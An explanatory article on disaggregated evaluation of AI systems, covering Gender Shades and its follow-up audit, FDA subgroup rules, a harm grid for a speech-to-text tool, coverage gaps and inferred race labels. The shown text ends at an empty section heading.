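# Testing for whom an AI system fails, across populations and uses

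## Why an average score does not show for whom a system fails

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately for different groups of people and reports each result. In an ordinary evaluation, developers run the system on cases with known answers and compute one score over all of them, such as the share of correct answers. This aggregate score is a reasonable way to compare two systems on the same cases, but it is a poor guide to how well a system will work for a particular person. A system can work much better for some people than for others, and the score is the same no matter whom the errors affect.

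*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A test set holds 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every case from group A right and every case from group B wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90% even though its accuracy for group B is zero.

An average score weights each group's accuracy by its share of the test cases. If a system gets every case right for group A, which supplies 90% of the cases, and every case wrong for group B, which supplies the other 10%, it scores 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. A group's failures can therefore lower the score by no more than its share of the cases, so a system that fails every member of a group supplying 2% of them loses only 2 points. Changing the mix of cases also changes the score, even with the same system. With 50 cases from each group it would score 50%,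 and with 99 from A and one from B it would score 99%. The 90% alone doesn't show each group's accuracy, because a system that errs on one case in ten in both groups gets the same score. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes this point about language models that stand in for human survey respondents, where a good overall match with real answers may mostly reflect the largest groups in the sample.

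### Groups, uses and kinds of error

In this literature, a group means people (or cases concerning them) who share one or more traits, such as age, language or skin tone. Some papers say "subgroup" or "slice". An intersectional group is defined by two or more traits, such as women with darker skin. The idea comes from the work of Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that the experiences of Black women differ from those of women overall and of Black people overall. Intersectional groups also matter because the score for "women", like the overall score, is an average. It covers women of every age and skin tone, so it can be high even when the system often fails for some of them.

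A use is a particular task in a particular setting, such as screening applicants for one job at one employer. The definition includes the setting because it affects the results. Barocas and colleagues describe a face-verification system that lets employees into a workplace. Testers can run it on a set of photographs, but these may not match the lighting at the door or the angle at which people hold their heads, and the test leaves out the guard who decides whether to act on the system's output. An average across uses can also hide a failure in one of them, just as an average across groups can. In an invented example, a transcription system gets 95% of dictated letters right and 60% of emergency calls, and the test set holds nine letters for every call. The overall score is 91.5%, which hides the much lower accuracy on emergency calls.

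Another weakness of accuracy is that it counts all errors alike. Many systems sort cases into positive and negative, such as scans that show disease and scans that do not. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. When positives are rare, a system can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a patient group for which a model had an accuracy of 91%, a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 85%. These figures imply that about 84 in every 1,000 cases were positive. The model would find 13 of the 84 and miss 71, while raising 18 false alarms among the other 916. A model that labelled every patient in the group healthy would have had a slightly higher accuracy,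 91.6%.

A breakdown by group also needs to separate the kinds of error. Which error matters more depends on the use. A missed disease delays treatment, while a false positive in police face recognition can put an innocent person under suspicion. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) reports that false positive and false negative rates in police face recognition both vary between groups.

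The discussion so far concerns differences in performance. Outputs that stereotype or demean people are a separate kind of harm and require other tests. For example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin tone in AI-generated images.

### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

In the spring of 2017, the best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial gender classifiers, programs that label a photographed face male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++ sold these as part of larger packages of face-analysis tools for software developers. None of the three companies reported performance on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation.

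Existing face datasets held few women with darker skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their portraits are on government websites under permissive licences. The six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations fall towards either the dark or the light end of the range of skin tones.

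Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Using two broad groups reduced the effect of one-step errors in judging skin type from a photograph. The labels for sex were based on names, titles and appearance, and they were binary because the products offered only two answers, a limitation that Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

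These are the percentages of faces that each product mislabelled:

| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper's own table puts the share of correctly labelled faces under the heading "positive predictive value", which normally means something else: of the faces that a product labels female, how many really are. The table seems to have swapped that row with the one for the true positive rate. The error rates above are sound.)

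A company could have advertised any of these products on its overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

The Face++ row is the best argument for testing intersectional groups. The product's error rate for all darker faces was 16.5%, but it mislabelled 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its best result for any group, and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Someone who tested by skin tone alone would have concluded that Face++ had trouble with dark skin in general. Testing by sex alone would have shown an error rate of 21.3% for women, but not that the rate was 6.0% for lighter-skinned women.

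Differences in image quality between countries cannot explain all the errors on darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, and the Rwandan and Senegalese ones varied more in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members of parliament covered the widest range of skin types. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's product mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Some of these groups are small. South Africa contributed only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a perfect result for them is weak evidence, but it contributed over 150 darker-skinned women. Why the products failed on these faces is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were scarce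 in the training data, but they could not check this because they had no access to that data.

The three companies received the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and it was published with the names included in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini reran the benchmark in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). For darker-skinned women, the error rate had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. The aggregate error rates also fell, to roughly 0.5% for Microsoft, 1.6% for Face++ and 4.4% for IBM. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, so the 19.3-point drop in Microsoft's error rate for them accounted for about 4.1 points of its 5.7-point aggregate improvement.

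Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product had an aggregate error rate of 8.7% and mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women; for Kairos, a smaller firm, the figures were 6.6% and 22.5%. Neither product made any errors on lighter-skinned men. These results, from the summer of 2018, were similar to those of the companies named in the first audit in 2017. Publicity probably accounts for much of the named companies' improvement since then, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their own rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies also knew what kind of benchmark they had failed. They had not been given the portraits, but the paper described the set closely enough for others to rebuild it, so some of their gain may not extend to other photographs.

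IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the benchmark, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. The auditors had counted every answer, but IBM had counted only those in which its software had more than 99% confidence. A buyer who saw only IBM's figure would not have known that it excluded the less confident answers.

Faces are the most studied case, but not the only one. Barocas and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial speech recognisers, all of which got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers. They also cite a test of six object-recognition systems on pictures of household items from fifty countries, in which every system did worse on pictures from poorer homes.

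### Exploratory tests, confirmatory tests and the example of medicine

The strength of such findings as evidence depends on whether the test was confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory test checks a hypothesis with a method the testers fixed beforehand, to give conclusive evidence. An exploratory test searches for hypotheses worth checking. Barocas and colleagues say that confirmatory testers have to account for everything that could affect performance, including the surroundings and people's behaviour as well as their demographic traits, or else they may mistake a coincidence in the data for a real difference. They think this is feasible mainly for a small number of important groups and where few other factors affect performance. By that standard, they regard most of the famous disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. The 2018 rerun of Gender Shades is closer to confirmatory, because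 the first audit had already fixed its groups, photographs and measure of error.

Medicine has faced these questions for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, treats confirmatory and exploratory trials under separate headings in its guidance *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). Since the early 1980s it has been concerned that a drug may act differently in women and men, in old and young patients, or in people of different races. For years it only issued guidelines asking companies to analyse their trial results by subgroup. It then found that in about half of cases companies were still not doing so consistently with data they had already collected, and issued a binding rule, *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998). The rule's current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires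 companies to present effectiveness and safety data by gender, age and racial subgroup, and to identify any dose change that a subgroup needs. The FDA can refuse to consider an application without a proper analysis by sex, according to the US health department's summary *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements* (2025).

The sleeping drug zolpidem shows why it can matter to break results down by group. According to a notice from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2013), women eliminate the drug more slowly than men, so more of them still have enough in their blood the next morning to impair their alertness. For certain immediate-release versions, the FDA therefore recommended a starting dose of 5 mg for women and either 5 or 10 mg for men. A single dose chosen for the average patient would have been too high for many women.

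Two criticisms of the 1998 rule apply almost unchanged to AI. One commenter warned that subgroup analyses would replace a largely theoretical risk of overlooking differences with a real risk of finding spurious ones. If any set of results is divided into enough groups, some group will look bad by chance. Another commenter called the rule close to meaningless because it covered only data that companies already had. The FDA did not dispute this limit, and the rule does not require anyone to enrol more patients from any group. An AI developer whose test set contains no elderly users could likewise report results for every group in the data and still report nothing about the elderly.

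To avoid both problems, a tester has to work in a certain order. The tester first lists the people and uses at stake, then finds out which of them the test data leave out. Next, the tester chooses a measure and a pass mark for each group, works out how many cases the smallest groups need, and writes all of this down before seeing any results. The tester has to repeat the test for each new use and, alongside it, search for failing groups that nobody listed, adding new cases as results come in. It is worth asking what a difference between two groups means only after these steps.

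## Listing the people and the uses to be tested

A tester can report results only for groups that somebody thought to list. A simple way to make the list is to draw a grid with a row for each use of the system and a column for each kind of person it affects. In each cell, the tester writes a plausible failure, the people most likely to suffer it, and the harm it would cause.

Three columns are enough to list the people affected by most systems. The first is for operators, who run the system or act on its output. The second is for the people it judges, whose faces, words or records it processes. The third is for bystanders, who belong to neither group but can still be affected by the output. Listing the groups separately helps because an error may harm one and not the others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that controls a workplace door. The employer may lose property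 if it admits a stranger, while an employee it turns away can't get to work and may feel singled out. A developer who talks only to the employer will probably hear more about strangers getting in than about employees being turned away.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, published a more detailed grid of this kind in *Oversight of AI* (2024), her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. She divides people into users and those affected, and each of these groups into intended and unintended. Unintended users include malicious users and people the developers forgot. Her rows are intended uses, unintended uses, and uses for which the system won't work at all.

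In an earlier op-ed for TIME, Mitchell filled in the chart for Google's Gemini, whose image generator had produced racially diverse Nazis and often failed to depict white people when users asked for them. She thought the developers had rightly foreseen that the generator might show too many white people but had overlooked one use, the depiction of historical scenes. A list of groups alone would leave out such uses.

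### A speech-to-text tool in the clinic and in court

Suppose a company sells a speech-to-text tool for clinic notes and court records. Some police forces also start using it to make body-camera footage searchable, which the company never planned for. A tester could fill in this grid before running a single test:

| Use | Operators | People judged (the speakers on record) | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
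| Clinic notes | The tool makes more errors for a doctor with a regional accent, who spends longer correcting notes. | A patient speaks through an interpreter and the note omits a symptom, which delays treatment. | A daughter mentions her own illness, and it ends up in her father's medical record. |
| Court records | A clerk who doesn't know a witness's dialect approves a faulty draft and has to answer for it. | The tool misquotes a witness who speaks African American English, and the error affects the verdict. | The tool replaces an unusual name in testimony with a common one, which throws suspicion on the wrong person. |
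| Body-camera search (unintended) | A detective searches for a phrase that the tool got wrong and misses evidence. | The transcript assigns an officer's words to a suspect, who appears to have confessed. | A neighbour speaks a language that the tool doesn't support, so her account is missing. |

These are guesses, and the next step is to look for evidence on each. The one about interpreters has direct support. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had three Spanish-speaking medical students act out five consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter, with 20 interpreting errors written into the scripts. They then played the recordings to two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of the errors and the other's repeated 12. The scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10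 errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's. In one scene the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, and one scribe then recorded "no other hearing problems". Twenty scripted errors are too few for precise rates, and the test used the versions available in August 2025, but the result is enough to put patients who use interpreters on the list.

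Other cells have indirect support. The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, cites a home healthcare study in which an Amazon service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Transcription systems are also well known to confuse speakers. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) describes how a clinician's question can turn into a statement by the patient, and Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) reports that researchers found frequent errors of this kind in transcripts of police footage. Speakers are harder to tell apart when relatives are present. According to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), family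 members in Singapore routinely take part in consultations and speakers there may switch languages mid-sentence, but most published evaluations of AI scribes have used English-speaking patients in simple consultations.

Each use needs its own row, because the same error can matter more in one use than in another. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderate accuracy is good enough for a voicemail transcript, since people can usually work out the meaning, but not for a court case, where exact wording matters. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would set up a task force to report on, among other things, whether transcription tools alter the words of people with a speech impediment, an unusual speech pattern, an accent or a dialect. Those groups are a decent first list for the court row.

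The neighbour in the last cell is easy to overlook because the system's failure to serve her doesn't show up in the scores. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) explains that a system may not offer Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole at all, which leaves speakers of those languages with no transcript from which to compute a word error rate. A tester has to list such people from knowledge of who lives in the area, because they don't appear in the output.

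### Turning people into groups

Before a description such as "a witness who speaks African American English" can be used in a test, someone has to decide what defines the group and who belongs to it. Barocas and colleagues discuss several such choices, and none has an answer that is right for every test.

Testers can define groups by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone, glasses or a stammer. Social categories shape how people fare in clinics and courts, so a tester who leaves them out may miss failures that add to existing injustice. But these categories differ between countries and over time, and it can be hard to say who belongs to them. Observable properties avoid some of these problems and may be closer to the cause of an error. They can also be hard to define (how short is short hair?), and results by hair length don't show whether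 a system fails more often for one gender. For speech, it is sensible to list both, because a tester who lists only linguistic factors can miss differences in accuracy related to social ones. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites a large audit of English speech recognisers in which accuracy was related to the geopolitical standing of the speaker's country of birth, even after the auditors had allowed for linguistic factors.

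Testers can ask people which groups they belong to or infer it. Self-reports are usually better, especially where official documents are wrong, as they may be about a transgender person's gender. But self-reports are often unavailable, and inferring race from a face or a voice may produce mistakes and labels people without their agreement. If testers have to infer, it is safer to record the property they observe, such as darker skin, than to treat it as proof of race.

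The tester also has to decide how many traits to combine when defining groups. The case for testing intersectional groups is as strong for speech as it was for faces. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a study in which speech recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. But combining traits greatly increases the number of recordings needed. Five dialects, two sexes and four age bands make 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 groups, and three uses make 120 cells. At 100 recordings per cell, the tester needs 12,000 recordings. Listing each trait separately takes only 11 groups, or 33 cells. A workable compromise is to list every single-trait group, add any intersections there is a reason to test, and leave the rest to automated search.

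A tester can examine the whole system or one of its components. It is better to start with the whole system, because its output is what harms people, and then test components to help explain a failure. Rabotin and colleagues looked only at finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether the scribes had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then used the interpreter's English instead. Testers can sometimes narrow down the source of a failure without access to the components. The comparison of five commercial speech recognisers used Black and white speakers saying the same words, so word choice couldn't explain the gap between the groups. This pointed to the component that models sound. Testers also need to include any system that runs earlier in the chain. A face-identification test that uses only photographs in which software has already found a face leaves out everyone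 whose face the software cannot find.

The last choice is whether to test in the laboratory or at the place of use. A laboratory test is cheaper and lets the tester present the same material to several systems, and outsiders can often run one without permission. A test in a real courtroom or at a workplace door also covers the surroundings and the staff. For example, a clerk who corrects the draft may catch most of the errors, or hardly any if the dialect is unfamiliar. Few testers can afford to do this for every cell, so it makes sense to test the whole list in the laboratory and then only the most serious cells at the place of use.

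### How developers choose groups in practice

Development teams seldom work from a grid. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops with each of seven teams on planning a disaggregated evaluation. Six of the seven worked on language products.

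The practitioners wanted to hear from people whom their systems might fail, and from experts on those groups, but their companies usually gave them contact only with customers and users, so they relied on their own experiences and identities. Some also considered testing on data from their colleagues, though one participant saw that this would only cover "people who type like us, talk like us". On a team that built a fraud detector for money-transfer companies, the fraud specialists wanted it strict and the business side wanted it lenient. They argued almost to the point of "a literal fight", as one member put it, but nobody had consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly block.

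Every team listed more people than it could test, and how they chose among them is the most worrying part of the study. Participants considered how severe a harm would be, but also how easy it would be to collect data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity might be, and which markets mattered most to the company. One team discussed British English because it could improve performance there quickly, although British speakers are hardly the people such systems treat worst. Considering publicity favours groups that can make a complaint go viral. Managers also wanted evidence of a disparity before they would pay for the tests that could provide it.

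The sample is small and most of the workshop teams made similar products, but published research has a comparable bias. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 healthcare AI studies from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups. Of these, 90% used demographic variables, mainly sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socio-economic variables such as insurance or income, 14% used clinical ones such as an existing disease, and 5% used institutional ones such as the make of scanner. A study could count in more than one category. None looked at disability or at patients with limited English. The percentages may not hold for healthcare AI in general, because the search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", but even these researchers,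 who had set out to study fairness, mostly used demographic variables.

Breaking results down by only a narrow set of variables, such as demographics, can hide failures. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an FDA-cleared breast-screening system performed about equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for groups defined by features of the image or the disease.

### Asking the people affected

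Mahamadou and colleagues also tried a better way of finding groups, by asking people about three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system. LabAlert flags blood tests that probably aren't worth repeating, HeartRead looks for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms (ECGs), and SendOff predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers spoke to 20 patients, clinicians and developers individually, and to eight more patients in two focus groups. Among other things, they asked whether a tool might harm some groups of patients or clinicians more than others.

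The answers yielded 11 groups, few of which would appear in a standard breakdown. Clinicians worried that LabAlert would discourage blood tests for patients at risk of bleeding, whose results can look stable just before the patients need close watching. They also mentioned patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate. A HeartRead developer pointed out that an ECG pattern suggesting disease in someone of northern European descent can be normal in a young Black athlete. For SendOff, patients were concerned about discharge instructions in a language the patient can't read well, and one wondered how well the tool would work for people treated outside Stanford.

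Most of these are informed suspicions about failures that nobody had yet measured. One exception came from a developer, who said that earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental illness. The interviews also couldn't replace the usual categories. One clinician could think of no way LabAlert would treat racial minorities unfairly, but that isn't evidence that it treats them fairly. The interviews did supply a mechanism for each suspicion, which testers can use to decide which cases to collect.

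Different people saw different problems, so a tester should talk to someone from every column of the grid for each use. It helps to ask for a concrete story of what the tool would get wrong, for whom, and what would happen next. Interviews can stop when they stop adding new cells. Madaio and colleagues warn against consultation for show, which takes up marginalised people's time and changes nothing. At a minimum, the tester should pay participants, let them add and reorder cells, and tell them afterwards which cells were tested and which were not.

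### Ranking the cells

Even a modest grid will have more cells than the budget allows. One participant in the study by Madaio and colleagues suggested multiplying each harm's severity score by the percentage of users in the affected group. This gives small groups little weight, even when the harm to them is serious. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients speak through an interpreter and risk a serious harm, scored 3, while the other 95% face a nuisance, scored 1. The serious harm gets 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and the nuisance gets 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the nuisance scores more than six times as high.

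A better rule scores the risk to one member of the group and ignores the group's size:

- Severity runs from 1 to 4: a nuisance, lost time or money, serious harm that can be put right, and death, lasting injury or loss of liberty.
- Likelihood runs from 1 to 3: 1 if there is evidence that the failure is rare, 2 if it is plausible or nobody knows, and 3 if someone has measured it in a similar system.
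- Existing disadvantage adds 2 points if the group already fares worse in that setting, because a further failure would compound the injustice.

The score is severity times likelihood, plus any points for disadvantage. For four cells of the speech-to-text grid, it might come out like this:

| Cell | Severity | Likelihood | Disadvantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness who speaks African American English, in court | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
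| Patient who speaks through an interpreter | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Doctor with a regional accent | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Daughter in the consulting room | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The tester works down from the top, but tests every cell with a severity of 4 whatever its score. Unknown cells get a 2 for likelihood because, with a 1, groups that nobody had studied would fall to the bottom of the list and stay unstudied. The numbers are crude, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. Two people should score the grid separately and then discuss the cells where they differ. Ease of testing should not affect the score, but it can affect the order of work as long as the cells that are hard to test stay on the list.

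### Groups that do not want to be counted

Some people don't want anyone to test the system on their behalf. Barocas and colleagues point out that a dataset recording who belongs to which group can do harm, and that people may object to an evaluation whatever its benefits. For an immigrant without papers, a file that links voices to nationality is a danger even if the tester means well. People may not want the system to be more accurate either, since face recognition can threaten them more when it works. Asking a disadvantaged group to supply the test data also puts the burden of fixing the system on those it already fails.

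Testers can't see the failure without counting who is affected. That is a strong reason to ask for people's help, but it doesn't entitle a tester to label them without their agreement. There are often less intrusive ways to test. A company can pay volunteers to read scripted testimony in their own dialect, so nobody has to label the real witnesses. It can test an observable property, such as a stammer, without recording race or nationality. An organisation the group trusts can hold the labels and release only the totals.

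If the group still refuses, the tester should keep its cell in the grid and mark it "untested". A refusal is no evidence that the system works for these people, so whoever deploys the system should not count the cell as a pass. A court could offer them a human stenographer or decide not to use the system in their cases.

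## Finding out who is missing from the test data

A cell can stay untested even when nobody objects, because the test data contain too few of the people in it. Before running the system, the tester should check every listed group for coverage, which means having enough cases from the group to say anything about it. A group can be missing in four ways:

- The data contain no cases from the group, or hardly any.
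- The data contain cases from the group, but no label shows which ones they are.
- The group's cases have no known outcome, because nobody admitted or treated these people, so the tester can't mark the system's answers right or wrong.
- The records have no category for the group, and its members end up under "other" or under another group's label.

Telling these gaps apart matters because more data of the same kind will fix only some of them. If a hospital's forms list only two options for sex, another 10,000 forms won't show how a system works for non-binary patients.

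### Counting combinations of traits

To find groups with too few cases, the tester counts the cases for each group and compares the counts with an outside source on the people the system will be used with. Suppose a clinic's bookings show that 5% of its patients use an interpreter. A test set of 600 consultations should then include about 30 with an interpreter. Matching the clinic's proportions isn't enough, though, because a group that makes up 1% of patients would have only six consultations in the test set.

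Gender Shades introduced its own benchmark after a count of the groups represented in existing face datasets. Barocas and colleagues report that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in IJB-A, a dataset for testing face recognition, and 4.4% of those in Adience, a dataset for testing age and gender classifiers.

Counting by one trait at a time can miss a hole where two traits meet. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, describe a search that finds such holes:

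1. Choose the traits, and sort continuous ones such as age into bands.
2. Set a minimum count.
3. Count the cases for every combination of values, including combinations that leave some traits open. "Women aged 65 or over", for example, leaves open whether the patient uses an interpreter.
4. Mark each combination that falls below the minimum.
5. Report a marked combination only if dropping any one of its traits brings the count up to the minimum.

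The last step keeps the report short. If the test data has too few older patients with interpreters, it must also have too few older women with interpreters, so listing the women separately adds nothing.

Here is an invented test set of 600 recordings for the speech-to-text tool in the clinic:

| | Women under 65 | Men under 65 | Women 65 or over | Men 65 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
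| Speaks directly | 150 | 140 | 95 | 85 | 470 |
| Speaks through an interpreter | 60 | 58 | 8 | 4 | 130 |
| Total | 210 | 198 | 103 | 89 | 600 |

Each of the three traits can take one of two values or be left open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to count. Taken one at a time, the traits look well covered, with 130 recordings with an interpreter, 192 of older patients, 313 of women and 287 of men. With a minimum of 30, the search finds one combination that falls short, older patients who speak through an interpreter, with 12 recordings. Adding 18 more would bring it to 30, but a second search would then find too few recordings of older women with interpreters, older men with interpreters, or both. Reaching 30 for each group takes 22 more recordings of these women and 26 more of these men.

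Asudeh and colleagues tried the search on a file of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published while investigating a tool for predicting reoffending. They used sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status, which make 600 combinations. With the minimum set at 10 people, every trait passed on its own, but the search reported 65 combinations that had too few people, 19 of them pairs of traits. One pair was Hispanic and widowed. The file contained only two such people, and both had offended several times. A system that labelled every widowed Hispanic person a reoffender would have got a perfect score for that group.

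The number of combinations grows quickly, and thirteen yes-or-no traits make about 1.6 million. A program can save work by skipping any combination narrower than one it has already found to have too few cases, but Asudeh and colleagues prove that no method is fast on every dataset. The list can also be too long to act on. For 1,000 Airbnb listings with thirteen traits and a minimum of 50 listings per combination, the search found several thousand combinations that fell short, but only one was a single trait and fewer than forty were pairs. It makes sense to start with the single trait and the pairs, since they describe the largest gaps.

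Someone who knows the field then has to remove combinations that cannot occur. This step can also remove combinations that describe real people. Asudeh and colleagues give pregnant men as an example of an impossible combination, but some transgender men become pregnant, and removing that combination would leave them off the list of gaps.

Asudeh and colleagues suggest a minimum count of about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics. They tested it by training a model on the ProPublica file with different numbers of Hispanic women. With none, the model's accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50%. It rose as they added women, with gains slowing at around 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout. They measured the group's accuracy on only 20 women, so each counted for five percentage points. The experiment also concerned how many cases a model needs for training, not how many a tester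 needs. A tester can use 30 to spot gaps in the data, but measuring an error rate precisely usually takes many more.

The search does not include the correct answer for each case, so testers should add it as another trait. If a group has 200 scans but only three show disease, its false negative rate is based on just those three cases.

### Cases without a group label

A tester can easily detect missing labels by counting the blanks and the entries marked "unknown". Sometimes the whole column is absent for legal reasons. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that US lenders must not discriminate by race, but outside mortgage lending they generally may not record an applicant's race.

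Without labels, the tester can still work out how bad the group's result could be. In the worst case, all the system's errors fall on that group. If the group is a share p of the data and the overall accuracy is a, its accuracy may be as low as

max(0, (a − (1 − p)) / p).

A system with 95% overall accuracy could therefore be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data. For a group that makes up 20%, its accuracy could be as low as (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 75%. Given the shares of darker-skinned women in the two face datasets, such a system could be right for as few as 32% of those in IJB-A and none of those in Adience.

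The share p has to come from another source, such as the clinic's bookings. Partial labels can raise the lower limit on the system's accuracy for the group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 recordings, about 50 of them from the group, and the system got 50 of the 1,000 wrong. Without labels, all 50 errors could be on the group's recordings, so the lower limit is zero. Now suppose labels show that 800 of the recordings, with 40 of the errors, come from other people. All the group's recordings must then be among the remaining 200, which contain ten errors. At worst, all ten are on the group's recordings, so the system's accuracy for the group is at least about 80%.

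Many organisations infer the missing labels instead. The usual method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. In a simplified case with two groups, 30% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. Someone with that surname lives in a district where 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live. The probability that this person is Black is (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%.

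Errors in these labels distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a system is wrong for 20% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants, a gap of 15 points. If 20% of the people labelled Black are really white, the measured error rate for that group is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If 5% of the people labelled white are really Black, the measured rate for that group is 5.75%. The measured gap is then 11.25 points, even though most of the labels are right.

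That calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their group, but often they are not. Xin and colleagues compared the inferred race of North Carolina voters with the race the voters had reported, and related the errors to car insurance premiums by postal area. The errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and were still related to premiums after controlling for other factors. Inferred race can therefore make a gap look too large or too small. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which it exaggerated the differences and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them.

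*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that, even with a better calculation, inferred labels alone generally cannot determine the gap between groups and can only narrow it to a range. Some organisations still use BISG in routine monitoring. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that at least keeps the probabilities rather than assigning each person to the most likely category. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls people's own reports the gold standard. If a tester can ask even a few hundred randomly chosen users which group they belong to, their answers will show how far to trust the inferred labels. Without those answers, inferred labels are better for deciding where to investigate than for concluding that a system has passed.

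### People whose outcome nobody knows

Counting cases can also make a group look better covered than it is. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups come to a hospital with chest pain, and doctors send 400 from group A for a scan but 100 from group B. A test of a system that predicts heart disease can use only these 500 people, since nobody knows who among the rest was ill. The doctors may have scanned only the most obvious cases in group B, which may also be the easiest for the system. If the system is right about 95 of the 100 scanned, its accuracy for all 1,000 people in the group could be anything from 9.5% to 99.5%.

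To detect this, the tester counts how many people in each group arrived, how many had the scan and how many have a result on file. Here, 40% of group A and 10% of group B have a known outcome. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible reasons why one ethnic group might have fewer scan results than others. Its members may face barriers to care or live near hospitals with different practices, or doctors may use a risk score that takes ethnicity into account. Lenders have a similar problem, because they have repayment records only for the people they lent to.

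Collecting more records through the same process will leave out the same people. A better remedy is to follow up a random sample of the people who were turned away, for example by offering them the scan or checking their later medical records. This sample still leaves out anyone who never reached the hospital, so the tester should also compare the people who did with the local population.

### Groups that no category names

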